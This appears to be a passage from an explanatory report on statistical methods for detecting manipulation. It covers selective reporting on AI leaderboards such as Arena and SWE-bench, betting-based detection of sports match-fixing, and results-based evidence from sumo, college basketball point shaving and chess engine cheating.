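The 391 failures are partly a result of comparing neighbours in the ranking. With 395 models packed closely together, most neighbours are bound to be nearly equal, though a model may still be clearly better than one fifty places below it. The failures also don't suggest that anyone cheated. Yang and Chen say that a failed test doesn't show hidden selection, or even that the higher-ranked model isn't better.

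Of the three claims that passed the ordinary test, two were no longer supported when the researchers assumed 27 tries and a correlation of at least 0.56. For the third, the correlation with the rival was too high for their statistical model, but the lead of 3.26 standard errors passed even the strictest test in the table, which requires no assumption about correlation. On a newer leaderboard version, the fourth-placed model passed every version of the test with a lead of 3.01 standard errors.

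The results in the Arena data were similarly mixed. The first-place model led by 2.47 standard errors, which is statistically significant for a single try but not for the best of 27 nearly independent ones. The experimental version of Llama 4 was in the top ten but led the next model by only 1.0 standard error. Another lead near the top, of 3.9 standard errors, remained significant after every correction.

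The method assumes that the provider fixed its set of candidates before seeing any scores. If engineers look at the first results, train a new version in response and test again, the guarantee no longer applies. Labs can hardly avoid doing some of this, so Yang and Chen suggest that evaluators ask for the number of candidates and a record of when the provider fixed them.

### Choosing the scoring setup

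A provider can also gain by choosing how to score its model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested four wordings of the instructions for MMLU questions and found average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A provider that runs the benchmark itself and reports the score from the best wording can therefore gain some tenths of a point without changing its model.

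The problem is bigger when another AI model judges the answers. Messing had three AI judges rate answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences connected with the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall result. In both his safety test and a test on political content, the usual standard error, which is based only on the number of questions, was less than half as large as it should have been.

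Adding more questions doesn't reduce this kind of error. If a judge scores bullet points too highly, it will do so on every question, and a provider that tests 27 variants against that judge can pick the one that benefits most from the bias. Yang and Chen summarise Messing's estimate of the scope for gaming as 56 points on the Elo scale with 27 variants, which a better design reduces to 32. This estimate is for scoring by AI judges, so it doesn't contradict Arena's figure of 11 points for human votes.

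Using several judges and wordings helps because their biases partly cancel out. In the safety test, Messing calculated that three judges and three wordings would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Running every combination would reduce it by only about a further 5%, at 120 times the cost. To remove the selected variant's advantage, an evaluator needs new judges as well as new questions, because the advantage would remain if the old judge scored the new questions.

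### Correcting for the winner's curse

A selected winner tends to look better than it is, which statisticians call the winner's curse. This affects leaderboards even if every provider submits just one model, because the top score is still the highest of many noisy scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much to subtract from the top score.

Their method uses every model's result on every task. They compared 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The method draws 268 of these tasks at random, allowing repeats, finds the model with the highest score on them, and measures how much that score exceeds the same model's score on all 500. It averages this excess over 5,000 draws and scales it down, because a score on 268 tasks is noisier than one on 500. The draws have to be smaller than the full set because the usual method, which draws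 500 tasks each time, becomes unreliable when several models are almost tied.

The two leaders had tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowers this to 78.3%. That 0.9-point difference is larger than seven of the 13 improvements to this benchmark's record in 2025. Thirteen models were too close together for Xu and colleagues to say which was best.

They tested the correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average error for the top position fell from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. This is good evidence that the method corrects for selection among the models on the leaderboard. It can't correct for variants that a provider tested and withdrew, because their results aren't in the data.

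An evaluator that holds the hidden results could include them when correcting the winner's score. Yang and Chen mention the "zoom correction", which needs every candidate's score. It allows mainly for candidates that had a realistic chance of winning, so it leaves a clear winner's score almost unchanged. SIREN, a method from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), avoids the problem by using one part of the sample to choose a model and another to score it. Nobody can do this afterwards if the provider has already used all the data to choose.

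### A drop on fresh data

That leaves one usable alert, which is a fall in a model's score between the votes on which the provider chose it and the votes that came in afterwards. An honest single try should be as likely to rise as to fall, whereas the best of many tries should usually fall. The evaluator calculates

$$z = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{fresh}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{before}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{fresh}}^2}}$$

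and raises an alert if z exceeds 1.65, which happens in 5% of honest cases. With 3,000 votes on each side, the score must drop by about 15 points. Assuming bell-shaped noise, the following table gives the test's power, the probability that it catches a provider that picked the best of 27.

| Fresh votes | Drop needed for an alert | Power if the 27 are identical | Power if their true scores vary by 15 points |
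|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 15 | 38% | 13% |
| 30,000 | 11 | 66% | 17% |

This is a weak test. The evaluator can collect as many fresh votes as it likes, but it can't reduce the noise in the old ones. In the last column, which is more realistic, the provider picked mostly on quality, so there is little luck to detect. Suppose an evaluator screened 100 launches, 20 of which were each the best of 27 such variants. With 3,000 fresh votes, it could expect four false alerts and two or three correct ones.

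The test works better on a provider's whole record. Over 20 launches, the random ups and downs largely cancel out while the average drop of 5 points remains, so the test's power rises from 13% to about 80% at the same 5% false alarm rate. This requires a provider that launches often and selects the same way each time, which reasonably describes the largest labs.

Besides noise, false alarms can occur because Arena's audience changes or the provider serves a slightly different model after the launch. Optional stopping would also produce a drop. Comparing the model with others over the same dates removes some of these effects. An evaluator should also test every launch, not only those that reached first place, because models noticed for a high score tend to fall back even if the provider tried only once.

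Arena could run the test easily, since it knows which votes came before the launch. An outsider can attempt it with two snapshots of the leaderboard. Suppose a model enters at 1,415 with 3,000 votes and later stands at 1,407 with 9,000. The later score still contains the first 3,000 votes, so the score on the 6,000 fresh votes must have been about

$$\frac{9000 \times 1407 - 3000 \times 1415}{6000} = 1403$$

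The visible drop is 8 points, but the real drop is 12, just short of the 13 needed for an alert. The calculation is approximate because Arena recomputes all its scores together, and it doesn't measure selection if the opening score already excludes the private votes.

Excluding the votes cast before the provider's choice is also the better remedy. If Arena published only the score from later votes, luck in private testing would not inflate that score on average, and nobody would need to know how many variants the provider had tried.

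## How do bookmakers and sports bodies detect a fixed match?

Someone who fixes a match for profit has to bet on it, and large bets move the odds and leave records. Monitoring firms compare the odds with a forecast of the match, and they examine who is betting, how much and when.

### Comparing the odds with a forecast

Odds are prices, but they convert easily into probabilities. At decimal odds of 5.0, a winning €1 bet returns €5, so the bettor breaks even if the outcome happens one time in five. Bookmakers offer slightly less than the fair price to leave themselves a margin, so the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to more than 100%. Dividing each by their sum corrects for this:

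$$p_i = \frac{1/o_i}{\sum_j 1/o_j}$$

For example, odds of 2.50 for a home win, 3.20 for a draw and 2.80 for an away win imply probabilities of 40%, 31% and 36%, which add up to 107%. Scaling them to total 100% lowers the probability of a home win to 37%.

The forecast comes from a statistical model based mainly on past results. Reade and Akie (2013), in *Using Forecasting to Detect Corruption in International Football*, built theirs on Elo ratings, the chess system whose scale Arena also uses. Once play begins, the model has to take account of the score and the time left. Suppose it predicts 2.7 goals per match, spread evenly over 90 minutes. If the score is still 0–0 after 70 minutes, it predicts 2.7 × 20/90 = 0.6 more goals, and the probability of at least one is

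$$1 - e^{-0.6} \approx 45\%$$

If bookmakers' odds at that moment imply a 75% chance of another goal, people are betting on a late goal much more heavily than the state of the match justifies. Software raises an alert when a gap like this exceeds a threshold. In *Using statistics to detect match fixing in sport*, Forrest and McHale (2019) describe systems that make this comparison in real time for football and tennis, using odds from websites around the world.

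Schneier (2010), in *Football Match Fixing*, quotes a news report about a fraud analyst who was watching a match he was sure was fixed. An away team would usually have about a 30% chance of winning, but the odds implied 85%. Ignoring the bookmaker's margin, a winning €100 bet on the away team would have returned about €118 instead of the usual €333. The fixers may not have placed all the bets that moved the odds. News of a fix often leaks, and other gamblers then join in, which moves the odds further. A fixer who keeps the secret and bets modestly is harder to catch.

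Tennis is simpler to model because a match has only two outcomes. If the favourite has an 80% chance of winning each set and has already won the first set of a best-of-three match, the opponent must win both remaining sets, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Odds that imply the opponent has a chance near 50% would be very hard to explain from the score.

In 2007, Nikolay Davydenko, ranked fourth in the world, won the first set 6–2 against Martín Vassallo Argüello, ranked 87th. According to The Daily Beast's *The Secret World of Tennis Gambling*, betting on the match then grew to ten times the usual amount. Davydenko withdrew in the third set, citing a stress fracture in his left foot. The betting exchange Betfair alerted the men's professional tour and cancelled every bet on the match. After an inquiry of more than a year, the tour cleared both players for lack of evidence.

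### Why the two should agree

Reade and Akie argue that a decent model and the bookmakers should arrive at similar probabilities because most of the useful information about a match is public. Suppose both give an away win a probability of p. Fixing the match for the away side raises the true probability to p + q, but only insiders know this. When they bet, the probability implied by the odds moves towards p + q while the model's forecast stays at p, so the gap is a rough estimate of q.

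They used this reasoning to check a claim by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that fixers had arranged the outcomes of almost 300 international matches between 2009 and 2012. They found only "mild evidence" of potentially corrupt outcomes in 9,567 matches, using pre-match odds from 63 bookmakers. This doesn't refute the claim, since fixers may have bet during the matches or on something other than the winner.

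The gap also reflects legitimate information that the model lacks. A bookmaker may hear that a striker is injured or that the pitch is waterlogged, but a model covering thousands of matches usually has no such data. Monitoring firms therefore need people who can find out why the odds moved.

### Looking for an innocent explanation

In escalation, human analysts review an alert and either dismiss it or report it to the authorities. VICE's *How to Catch a Match Fixer* describes an alert coming in at an office of Sportradar, a sports data company, where about half a dozen analysts were following scores and odds on two or three screens each. According to FIFA's *Betting Fraud Detection System*, football's world governing body uses Sportradar's system to monitor all its tournaments under a 2017 agreement.

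Team news and injuries are the obvious things to check. At a tournament in Luxembourg in October 2009, Caroline Wozniacki withdrew with an injury while leading 7–5, 5–0. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2016) recalled that her father and coach had told her on court to retire because she would be unfit to play the next day. Anyone who overheard and understood him had a good reason to bet on her opponent. A screen based on the score would have put the opponent's chances near zero, so a rush of honest bets on her would have set off an alert.

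The bookmaker may also have set the wrong price. The Sports Integrity Initiative reports that investigators normally confirm a pattern as suspicious only after asking bookmakers about such legitimate reasons. Investigators also check whether unusually large bets continue after bookmakers cut the odds. Bettors exploiting a pricing mistake should stop once it is corrected, but someone who knows the result can still profit at the lower odds.

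Estimates differ on how many alerts have an innocent cause. The expert in Fortune thought "very few" did. But an American monitoring firm, whose clients include the NBA and large bookmakers, told Sports Illustrated (2023) that its analysts flagged three or four cases a week and found a plausible explanation for about half. The expert may have been thinking only of cases that still looked suspicious after a first check. The firm's figure is more useful because it comes from daily work, though a plausible explanation isn't always the true one.

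### Looking at individual accounts

Odds can stay still while a match is being fixed. A popular market attracts so much money that the fixers' bets hardly change the price, and bets on a minor event such as a throw-in don't affect the odds on who will win. Researchers therefore also study the amount of money staked. Deutscher, Humphreys and colleagues (2017) examined betting volumes on Betfair for 1,251 matches in Germany's top football league and found systematically heavier betting when either of two referees was in charge. This pattern justifies a closer look at those matches, but gamblers might also bet more on a referee's matches for honest reasons, such as his habit of awarding penalties.

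Investigators can't tell from the total volume of bets whether the money came from one rich fan or from forty people acting together. For that they need individual customers' records, which only the bookmakers hold. Sportradar's *Integrity in Action* describes how its system, now called UFDS AI, combines odds from more than 600 bookmakers with account data from hundreds of betting operators. In one recent case, the odds on the result of a football match remained stable, but a group of accounts that rarely bet on corner kicks suddenly staked similar, unusually high amounts on them within narrow windows of time. The software flagged the accounts, and analysts confirmed that the betting was suspicious. Sportradar concedes that its analysts alone might have missed the pattern.

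Each of these signs is weak evidence by itself, since people sometimes try new kinds of bet. The combination is much harder to explain without a fix, although a popular tipster who recommended a corner bet to thousands of followers might produce a similar pattern. Sportradar doesn't report whether anyone proved a fix in this case.

According to the expert in Fortune, fixers who want to win a lot must spread their money across many accounts because bookmakers close or restrict individual ones. This helps investigators, because the same network of accounts may have bet on earlier suspicious matches. A new account whose first bet is a large one on an obscure match also deserves attention, since it may replace one that a bookmaker has closed.

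### From a bookmaker to the authorities

Fixers can spread their accounts over several bookmakers, so each sees only a few odd bets. The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA) exists partly to pool bookmakers' observations. It has more than 90 betting companies as members, and according to its *Q2 Integrity Report 2026* (2026), it analyses their customers' activity on over 1.5 million sports events a year. If the betting on an event looks suspicious, IBIA alerts the relevant authority, usually a sports body or a gambling regulator, which decides whether to investigate.

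Who receives the alert depends on the event. IBIA reported nine tennis alerts in the second quarter of 2026. Two concerned events outside the main tours, so IBIA passed them to the International Tennis Integrity Agency as intelligence only, though the agency's anti-corruption rules may still cover some of the players. All three table tennis alerts in that quarter concerned events outside the international federation's competitions, where it's less clear who would investigate.

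Since January 2025, Sportradar has run its own exchange where bookmakers share suspicions in real time. An outside alert can begin with odds, account records or a bookmaker's report, and the best cases probably have all three.

### How many suspicious matches there are

| Firm and period | Suspicious cases | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Sportradar, 2024 | 1,128 matches | One in 608 |
| Sportradar, 2025 | 1,116 matches | One in 709 |
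| IBIA, 2024 | 232 alerts | Not given |
| IBIA, 2025 | 300 alerts | About one in 5,000 |
| IBIA, January to March 2026 | 70 alerts | Not given |
| IBIA, April to June 2026 | 76 alerts | Not given |

These figures are the firms' own counts of suspicious matches. Sportradar calls its figures "indicative" because it doesn't monitor every competition in the same way. The one in 5,000 figure for IBIA is the 300 alerts in its *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) divided by the 1.5 million matches it monitors. The first-quarter figure comes from IBIA's *Q1 Integrity Report 2026* (2026).

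The two firms' rates for 2025 differ by a factor of seven. Both could be right, since the firms monitor different bookmakers and have different thresholds for reporting a case, but the gap means that neither rate can be used as an estimate of how common match-fixing is.

Even the trend within one firm's figures is hard to interpret. Sportradar presents the fall in its rate of suspicious matches, from one in 608 in 2024 to one in 709 in 2025, as an improvement, but the number of suspicious matches hardly changed. The rates imply that it monitored about 690,000 matches in 2024 and 790,000 in 2025, so nearly all of the fall comes from the additional matches. The rate also depends on the mix of sports. Sportradar flagged one in 326 football matches but only one in 3,700 table tennis matches, and table tennis made up about 30% of the matches it monitored. Without table tennis, the overall rate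 for 2025 would have been about one in 520.

Regulators interpret the number of reports cautiously. Britain's Gambling Commission treats the number it receives as an indicator of vigilance as well as risk. *MGA Review* (2026), the Maltese regulator's review of how bookmakers handle suspicious bets, reports that a low number can reflect tight risk controls. A bookmaker that accepts only small bets is of little use to a fixer and may have nothing to report. But the regulator also found gaps in monitoring and escalation, which would lower the number because some suspicious bets would be missed or not reported.

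### How many alerts are true?

Fixed matches are rare, so even an accurate screen produces many false alarms. Suppose that 0.5% of matches are fixed. This is the base rate, meaning how common manipulation is among all the matches screened. Suppose also that the screen catches 90% of fixes and wrongly flags 1% of honest matches. Among 10,000 matches, 50 are fixed, and the screen catches 45 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 honest ones. The probability that a flagged match really is fixed is therefore

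$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.90}{0.005 \times 0.90 + 0.995 \times 0.01} \approx 31\%$$

About seven in ten alerts are for honest matches, even though the screen correctly classifies 99% of honest matches and 90% of fixed ones. The next table holds the 90% constant and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of matches fixed | True alerts if 1% of honest matches are flagged | True alerts if 0.1% are flagged |
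|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.5% | 31% | 82% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% |

Monitoring firms can raise the share of their alerts that are real fixes by concentrating on competitions where fixing is common (further down the table) or by having analysts reject more false alarms. If the analysts dismiss nine in ten of the false alarms and, by mistake, one in ten of the true ones, about 40 fixes and 10 honest matches remain, so 80% of the reported cases are real. However, the whole process then catches 81% of fixes instead of 90%. The review achieves this only if the analysts use information the software lacked, such as details from a call to the bookmaker, because looking at the same odds for longer would add little.

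In 2025, Sportradar reported 1,116 matches as suspicious. This was 0.14% of all matches, so it can't have wrongly reported much more than 0.14% of the honest ones, which is much better than the 1% in the example. But the total doesn't show how many reports were correct, because it could include 1,000 real fixes or 200. Sportradar also said that over 99.5% of events were free from suspicion, but some of those could still have been fixed.

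The company also reports that suspicious matches identified with AI rose from 436 to 682 in a year, which it credits to "enhanced precision". Precision is the share of flagged matches that really are fixed, so it could rise or fall as the number of flags increases.

The 90% in the example is the hardest number to obtain. In *Why don't statistics reveal when sports matches have been fixed?*, Lucy (2016) measures the strength of evidence by dividing its probability if the match was fixed by its probability if it wasn't. In the example this ratio is 0.90/0.01, or 90, which raises the odds of a fix from 1:199 to 90:199. Past matches provide a good estimate of the 0.01, but Lucy points out that there is very little data on deliberately thrown games from which to estimate the 0.90.

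Jewell and Reade (2020), in *On fixing international cricket matches*, worked with 18 one-day matches known to have been fixed. If a detection system caught 16 of them, its true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 65% to 99%, because the sample is so small. Known fixes are also likely to be the clumsy ones, so the system might do worse on fixes nobody has discovered.

### What independent tests have found

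In 2015, Sportradar and UEFA, European football's governing body, asked Forrest and McHale of the University of Liverpool to evaluate the system Sportradar used for football. The university's account of the project, *Anti-Match Fixing*, reports that UEFA then considered the betting evidence reliable enough to support sanctions. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later accepted the researchers' findings, which it called "unrebutted". However, the account gives no rate of false alarms or missed fixes, and the court's acceptance of unrebutted findings does not show how well the system performs on known cases.

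Outside academics did the evaluation, but Sportradar and one of the sports bodies using the system had asked for it. Sportradar also has commercial interests on both sides of the betting market. It supplies data and odds to about 800 gambling operators and sells integrity services to more than 400 sports bodies, according to Sports and Crime Briefing. Two short sellers, who profit if its shares fall, have alleged that parts of its business contradict its public statements. Whether or not they are right, Sportradar benefits if its detection system has a good reputation, and outsiders can't check most of the system's verdicts.

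The most detailed public test of a screen similar to these is by Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity at Stake*. A large European bookmaker gave them the bets its customers had placed during 1,097 matches in Serie B, Italy's second division, between 2018 and 2021. The researchers predicted how much money customers would stake on each team in each minute. In simplified form, their model is

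$$\log(\text{stake}_t) = \text{match situation}_t + s_t + \text{noise}, \qquad s_t = 0.985\,s_{t-1} + \text{recent events} + \text{noise}$$

The match situation includes the teams' strengths, the score, red cards and the minute. The term s stands for how lively the betting is at that moment, which nobody observes directly. Because of the factor of 0.985, s changes slowly, and without new events, half of any burst of activity would remain after about 46 minutes.

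The researchers flagged every minute in which the stakes on a team were above the 99.8th percentile of the model's predictions. They found 195 such minutes in 174 matches, fewer than the roughly 400 that chance alone would have produced if every match were honest and the model exact.

The flagged bets did badly. The researchers found 175 cases of a team attracting at least one unusual burst of money in a match. The team won in only 30 of these cases (17%), while the odds at the flagged moments implied an average of about 24%. In the three minutes after a burst, the backed team scored less often than its opponent. Staking the same amount on every flagged bet would have lost 40% of the money, compared with the bookmaker's average margin of 8.7%. The people placing these bets therefore probably didn't know the results in advance.

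The match between Lecce and Brescia on 9 February 2021 looked especially suspicious. In the 13th minute, customers staked 20.53 units on Brescia, when the model gave only a 1% chance that stakes would exceed 0.47 (the bookmaker had rescaled the amounts to keep them confidential). Four more bursts followed before half-time, although one was just short of the threshold. The odds gave Brescia about an 18% chance of winning, and bets on a Brescia win lost when the match ended 2–2.

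The sizes of the bets suggest that many of the flags may be ordinary betting, with single customers staking large round sums in quiet markets. Of the 20 most extreme amounts, 14 are close to 51, 77 or 103 units, which are roughly in the ratio 2:3:4. Account records would settle the question, but the researchers had only the totals for each minute.

No one has confirmed a fix in any of these matches, so the test can't measure how many real fixes the method would catch. It is also weak evidence of Sportradar's accuracy, since Sportradar can draw on many bookmakers, account data and analysts. But it does show that betting can be extremely unusual without any sign that the bettors had inside information, and that a screen without a second stage would waste a lot of investigators' time.

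Journalists have instead looked at players' records over time. *How we used data to investigate match fixing in tennis* (Templon) describes a 15-month BuzzFeed News investigation that looked for heavy betting against a player before a loss. *Match Fixing in Tennis* (Schneier, 2016) reports that 15 players regularly lost matches in which lopsided betting had shifted the odds, and that for four of them, the chance of a record that bad was less than 1 in 1,000.

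Screening many players produces some unlikely records by chance. Among 500 honest players, the probability of at least one such record is about 40%, though four would be very surprising. More seriously, the calculation used the bookmakers' initial odds. If news of an injury moves the odds and the player then loses, the loss looks improbable by the initial odds even though everyone knew why it was likely. A player with frequent injuries could build up a damning record this way. The analysis is good reason to investigate those players but isn't enough to convict any of them.

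### Fixes that betting data misses

Betting data is scarcest for the minor matches that may be easiest to fix. *Machine learning takes on match fixing* (University of Auckland, 2023) argues that monitoring often misses fixes in less popular sports and leagues. The researchers were presenting a rival method, but their argument is sound, because normal betting is harder to predict when few people bet, and some minor matches have no betting market. Live betting is also hard to monitor because, as Winkelmann and colleagues note, the odds fluctuate strongly and there is little time to spot a pattern. Sportradar found live betting in 77% of the football matches it considered suspicious in 2025.

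A system also finds more fixes in the markets it monitors most closely. The Asser Institute's *The Odds of Match Fixing* (2015) examined five years of football matches that Sportradar had flagged. Almost all the suspicious betting was in the most popular markets, such as the result and the number of goals, according to Inside World Football's *New report dispels betting pattern myths in the murky world of match-fixing*. Fixers may really make their money there, because small markets have low betting limits. But the sample contained only cases that Sportradar's system had detected, so it can't show that fixes elsewhere were rare. In cricket, Sportradar detected more than three times as many suspicious matches in 2025 as in any previous year, and 91% of them involved single events within a match, such as the number of runs in an over.

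Fixers can also bet with bookmakers whose accounts monitors cannot see. According to IBIA's report for the second quarter of 2026, regulated companies received only 5% of Ontario's online sports betting revenue in 2022, before competition had taken hold, but over 90% from 2024. In most other Canadian provinces, their share is still in the low double digits. IBIA's members would benefit from more markets like Ontario's, so it has a reason to stress this, but it is right that nobody can check the customer records of an offshore bookmaker that refuses to share them.

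Some fixes involve no betting. Winkelmann and colleagues mention the Italian club Catania, whose management arranged five matches to avoid relegation, as investigators revealed in 2015. Such a fix would show up in the betting market only if someone who knew about it also placed a bet.

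## Can manipulation be found from results alone?

When nobody bets on a fix, investigators may have only the results as evidence. A single odd result proves little, because favourites often lose honestly. But cheats tend to have a reason to cheat at particular moments, so economists compare results at those moments with results when the reason is absent. Chess and anti-doping officials instead check whether competitors have strayed too far from their own normal level.

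### One win short in sumo

An elite sumo wrestler fights fifteen bouts in a tournament. He is sure to rise in the rankings if he wins at least eight, and he falls if he wins fewer. Duggan and Levitt (2002) studied more than 32,000 bouts between January 1989 and January 2000 in *Winning Isn't Everything*. They found that the eighth win was worth about 11 places in the rankings, while any other win was worth about 3, and they valued one place at roughly $3,000 a year. On the last day, a wrestler with a 7–7 record therefore gains about $33,000 by winning, while an opponent who already has eight wins gives up only about $9,000 by losing, so both can profit from a deal in which the opponent agrees to lose.

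If all wrestlers were equally good and every bout honest, 19.6% would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. In fact, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight.

Duggan and Levitt then looked at individual bouts, comparing each with other bouts between the same two men to allow for differences in ability. Wrestlers who needed one more win on the last day won about 75% of the time instead of the expected 50%. The excess was about 15 percentage points on the day before and 11 points the day before that, and by the eleventh day it had vanished. Suppose an honest bout is a coin toss, a fixed bout is a certain win, and r is the share of bouts that are fixed. Then

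$$0.5\,(1-r) + r = 0.75, \qquad r = 50\%$$

So half of these last-day bouts would be fixed, if fixing explains the whole excess.

A wrestler who badly needs a win may simply fight harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that extra effort wouldn't produce. The most telling pattern appeared when the same two men next met. A wrestler who had won when he needed it was about 10 percentage points less likely to win that next bout than the bouts before the crucial one, as if he were repaying a debt. By the meeting after that, his results were back to normal. Wrestlers who had lost the crucial bout showed no such dip.

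The excess wins also disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were reporting allegations of match-rigging, and in matches where the opponent was in the running for a prize and so had something to lose. Wrestlers live in training houses called stables. If wrestlers from two stables usually did well against each other when they needed a win, the next one who needed a win did well too. Greater effort is unlikely to explain this reciprocity between stables.

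Wrestlers who met often should find it easier to trust each other, and so to trade wins, but the number of recent meetings made no difference. The repayments covered only about two thirds of the excess wins, so Duggan and Levitt suspect that money changed hands as well, though they had no data on payments. Still, it's hard to think of an innocent explanation for the dip, the media effect and the stables together. In 2011, text messages on wrestlers' phones confirmed that some of them had been arranging bouts.

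None of this identifies a particular fixed bout. Even if half of the last-day bouts were fixed, a third of the wrestlers who got their eighth win that day would have won it honestly (25 out of 75), and a tribunal couldn't ban anyone on those odds. The method also needs unusually structured data, with thousands of bouts, a sharp threshold that everybody knows about, and pairs of opponents who meet repeatedly.

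### Point shaving and the wrong comparison

In American basketball, people often bet on the margin of victory. If bookmakers set the margin, called the point spread, at 14 points, a bet on the favoured team pays only if it wins by more than 14. In point shaving, a bribed player on the favoured team misses a few shots so that the team wins by less than the spread. The player gives up very little because the team still wins.

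Wolfers (2006), in *Point Shaving*, looked for traces of this in college basketball. He assumed that honest results fall evenly on both sides of the point spread s, so that a favourite should win by slightly too little as often as by slightly too much:

$$P(0 < \text{margin} < s) = P(s < \text{margin} < 2s)$$

Point shaving turns some wins by more than the spread into wins by less than the spread. Suppose that in 1,000 games with a 14-point spread, the favourite wins by 1 to 13 points 430 times and by 15 to 27 points 370 times. If the two counts would be equal without point shaving, it changed 30 results. About half of all favourites fall short of the spread anyway, so 30 changed results imply about 60 attempts, or 6% of the games.

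Wolfers estimated the rate of point shaving among strong favourites at about 6%, from a sample of 44,120 games played between 1989 and 2005. *A case study in sports law analytics* puts this at roughly 500 corrupt games, or 1% of the total. KSUT's *Economist Claims to Have Evidence of Point Shaving* (2006) reported that the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs college sport, maintained that point shaving was rare.

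Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, asked whether the lopsided margins also appear in games that were unlikely to have been fixed. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Researchers dispute study pointing to college basketball point shaving* describes how they compared two groups of games. In 4,350 games, the spread had widened before the start, which suggests that more money was going on the favourite. Fixers would have bet the other way, so point shaving was unlikely in these games. In another 4,956 games, the spread had narrowed or stayed the same. The margins were about equally lopsided in both groups.

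Fixers might have bet too little to move the spread, so Bernhardt and Heston also examined games between minor teams for which Las Vegas bookmakers offered no spread. They worked out a substitute spread from published ratings of team strength. Again, favourites won by slightly less than the spread more often than by slightly more.

Their explanation is that a team with a small lead near the end holds on to the ball to protect that lead. Both sides then get fewer chances to score, and the lead stops growing. A team that is far ahead doesn't need to do this, so its lead can keep growing. Under this explanation, the lopsided margins result from teams trying to win and don't require any team to limit its margin on purpose.

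Gregory (2018), in *Basketball scoring patterns*, tested this idea with a simulation. He used the first halves of 5,258 games to estimate how quickly teams shoot and how often they score, then simulated second halves in which teams tried only to win. Wolfers's test wrongly indicated point shaving in about 7% of the simulated games with favourites of more than 16 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from the figure for real games. In the real data, half-time leads were nearly symmetrical, so the asymmetry arises in the second half, when protecting a lead starts to matter.

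Borghesi (2008), in *Widespread corruption in sports gambling*, found the same pattern in professional basketball and American football, even though well-paid professionals would risk a great deal for a modest bribe. Diemer and Leeds (2010), in *Point Shaving in NCAA Basketball*, offer some evidence for point shaving. They report that the pattern grows with the incentive to shave points and is not significant in post-season games, where players care more about winning. But there are far fewer post-season games, and a pattern can fail to reach significance just because the sample is small.

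Bernhardt and Heston's comparison is strong evidence against a large excess of point shaving in the games where it was plausible, but it could miss a rate of 2% or 3%. If about 80% of games fall in one of the two bands, the difference between their two groups has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points. Players do sometimes shave points, and in October 2025 a federal gambling investigation was reportedly looking into college basketball (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2025).

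Wolfers had no group of honest games to compare with, so he used a mathematical assumption about what honest games look like. Gregory (2017), in *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?*, points out that Wolfers himself called the evidence only "prima facie". In a good comparison group, people face the same innocent pressures as in the suspicious cases but have no reason to cheat. Duggan and Levitt came close by comparing wrestlers who needed a win with others who needed one just as badly but competed while reporters were watching.

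Such a group can be hard to find in tennis, for example. Rodenberg and Feustel, in *Forensic Sports Analytics*, found that players made less effort in the first round, where fixing is more likely, even after allowing for the bigger gaps in skill in those matches. But a tired player might also lose early on purpose to rest for next week's event. First-round matches differ from later ones in too many ways for the drop in effort to measure fixing.

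### Computer help in chess

Chess programs, called engines, are now far stronger than any human, so a player with a hidden phone or earpiece can win by playing an engine's moves. One way to check for this is to count how often the player chose the engine's top move. Done carelessly, this can make honest play look like cheating. In the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik of cheating because about 78% of his moves matched those of an engine called Fritz. *Motivation*, by the Ethics Commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, explains that most of the 32 moves in question were forced, so any strong player would have found them. The commission punished the accusers.

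The computer scientist Kenneth Regan built the only method that FIDE had approved when it wrote its 2024 rules. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) gives the normal rates at which players' moves match a chess engine's. A modest club player rated 1400 matches the engine on about 39% of moves, a player rated 2100 on about 50%, and a player at world championship level, rated 2800, on about 61%. The range is narrow partly because perhaps a fifth of positions have an obvious best move.

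Regan first screens all the players in an event against the average for their rating. If a result looks unusual and there is other reason for concern, he runs a slower full test, which takes hours of computing per game. It estimates the probability of every legal move in every position the player faced. According to Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, the basic formula is

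$$p_i = p_1^{\,\exp(\beta\,\delta_i)}$$

where p₁ is the probability of the best move, δᵢ is how much worse move i is, and β depends on the player's skill. If the best move has a probability of 50%, a slightly worse one whose exponent is 2 has a probability of 25%, and a move with an exponent of 3 has 12.5%. In a forced position, p₁ is close to 100%, so a match there counts for almost nothing. Regan says the most common outcome of a full test is that the player had unusually easy positions and the suspicion fades.

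Adding up the probabilities gives the number of matches to expect. The z-score is the difference between the actual and the expected number, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{\text{matches} - \sum p_1}{\sqrt{\sum p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

Regan also measures how much the player's inferior moves worsened their position and gives credit for moves as good as the engine's first choice. He combines the three measures into one score.

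FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set the thresholds for action. The last column of the table assumes 100,000 honest performances, roughly the number of entries in prize-giving events each year.

| z-score | Chance for an honest player | What FIDE does with it | Honest players above it, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | Counts it in support of other evidence | 621 |
| 4.25 | About 1 in 94,000 | Presumes cheating online | 1 |
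| 5.00 | About 1 in 3.5 million | Presumes cheating in person | 0.03 |

Once FIDE opens proceedings against a player above the relevant presumption threshold, the player has to prove their innocence. The threshold is lower online because cheating is more common there. Regan estimates that between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 players cheat online, compared with 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 in person.

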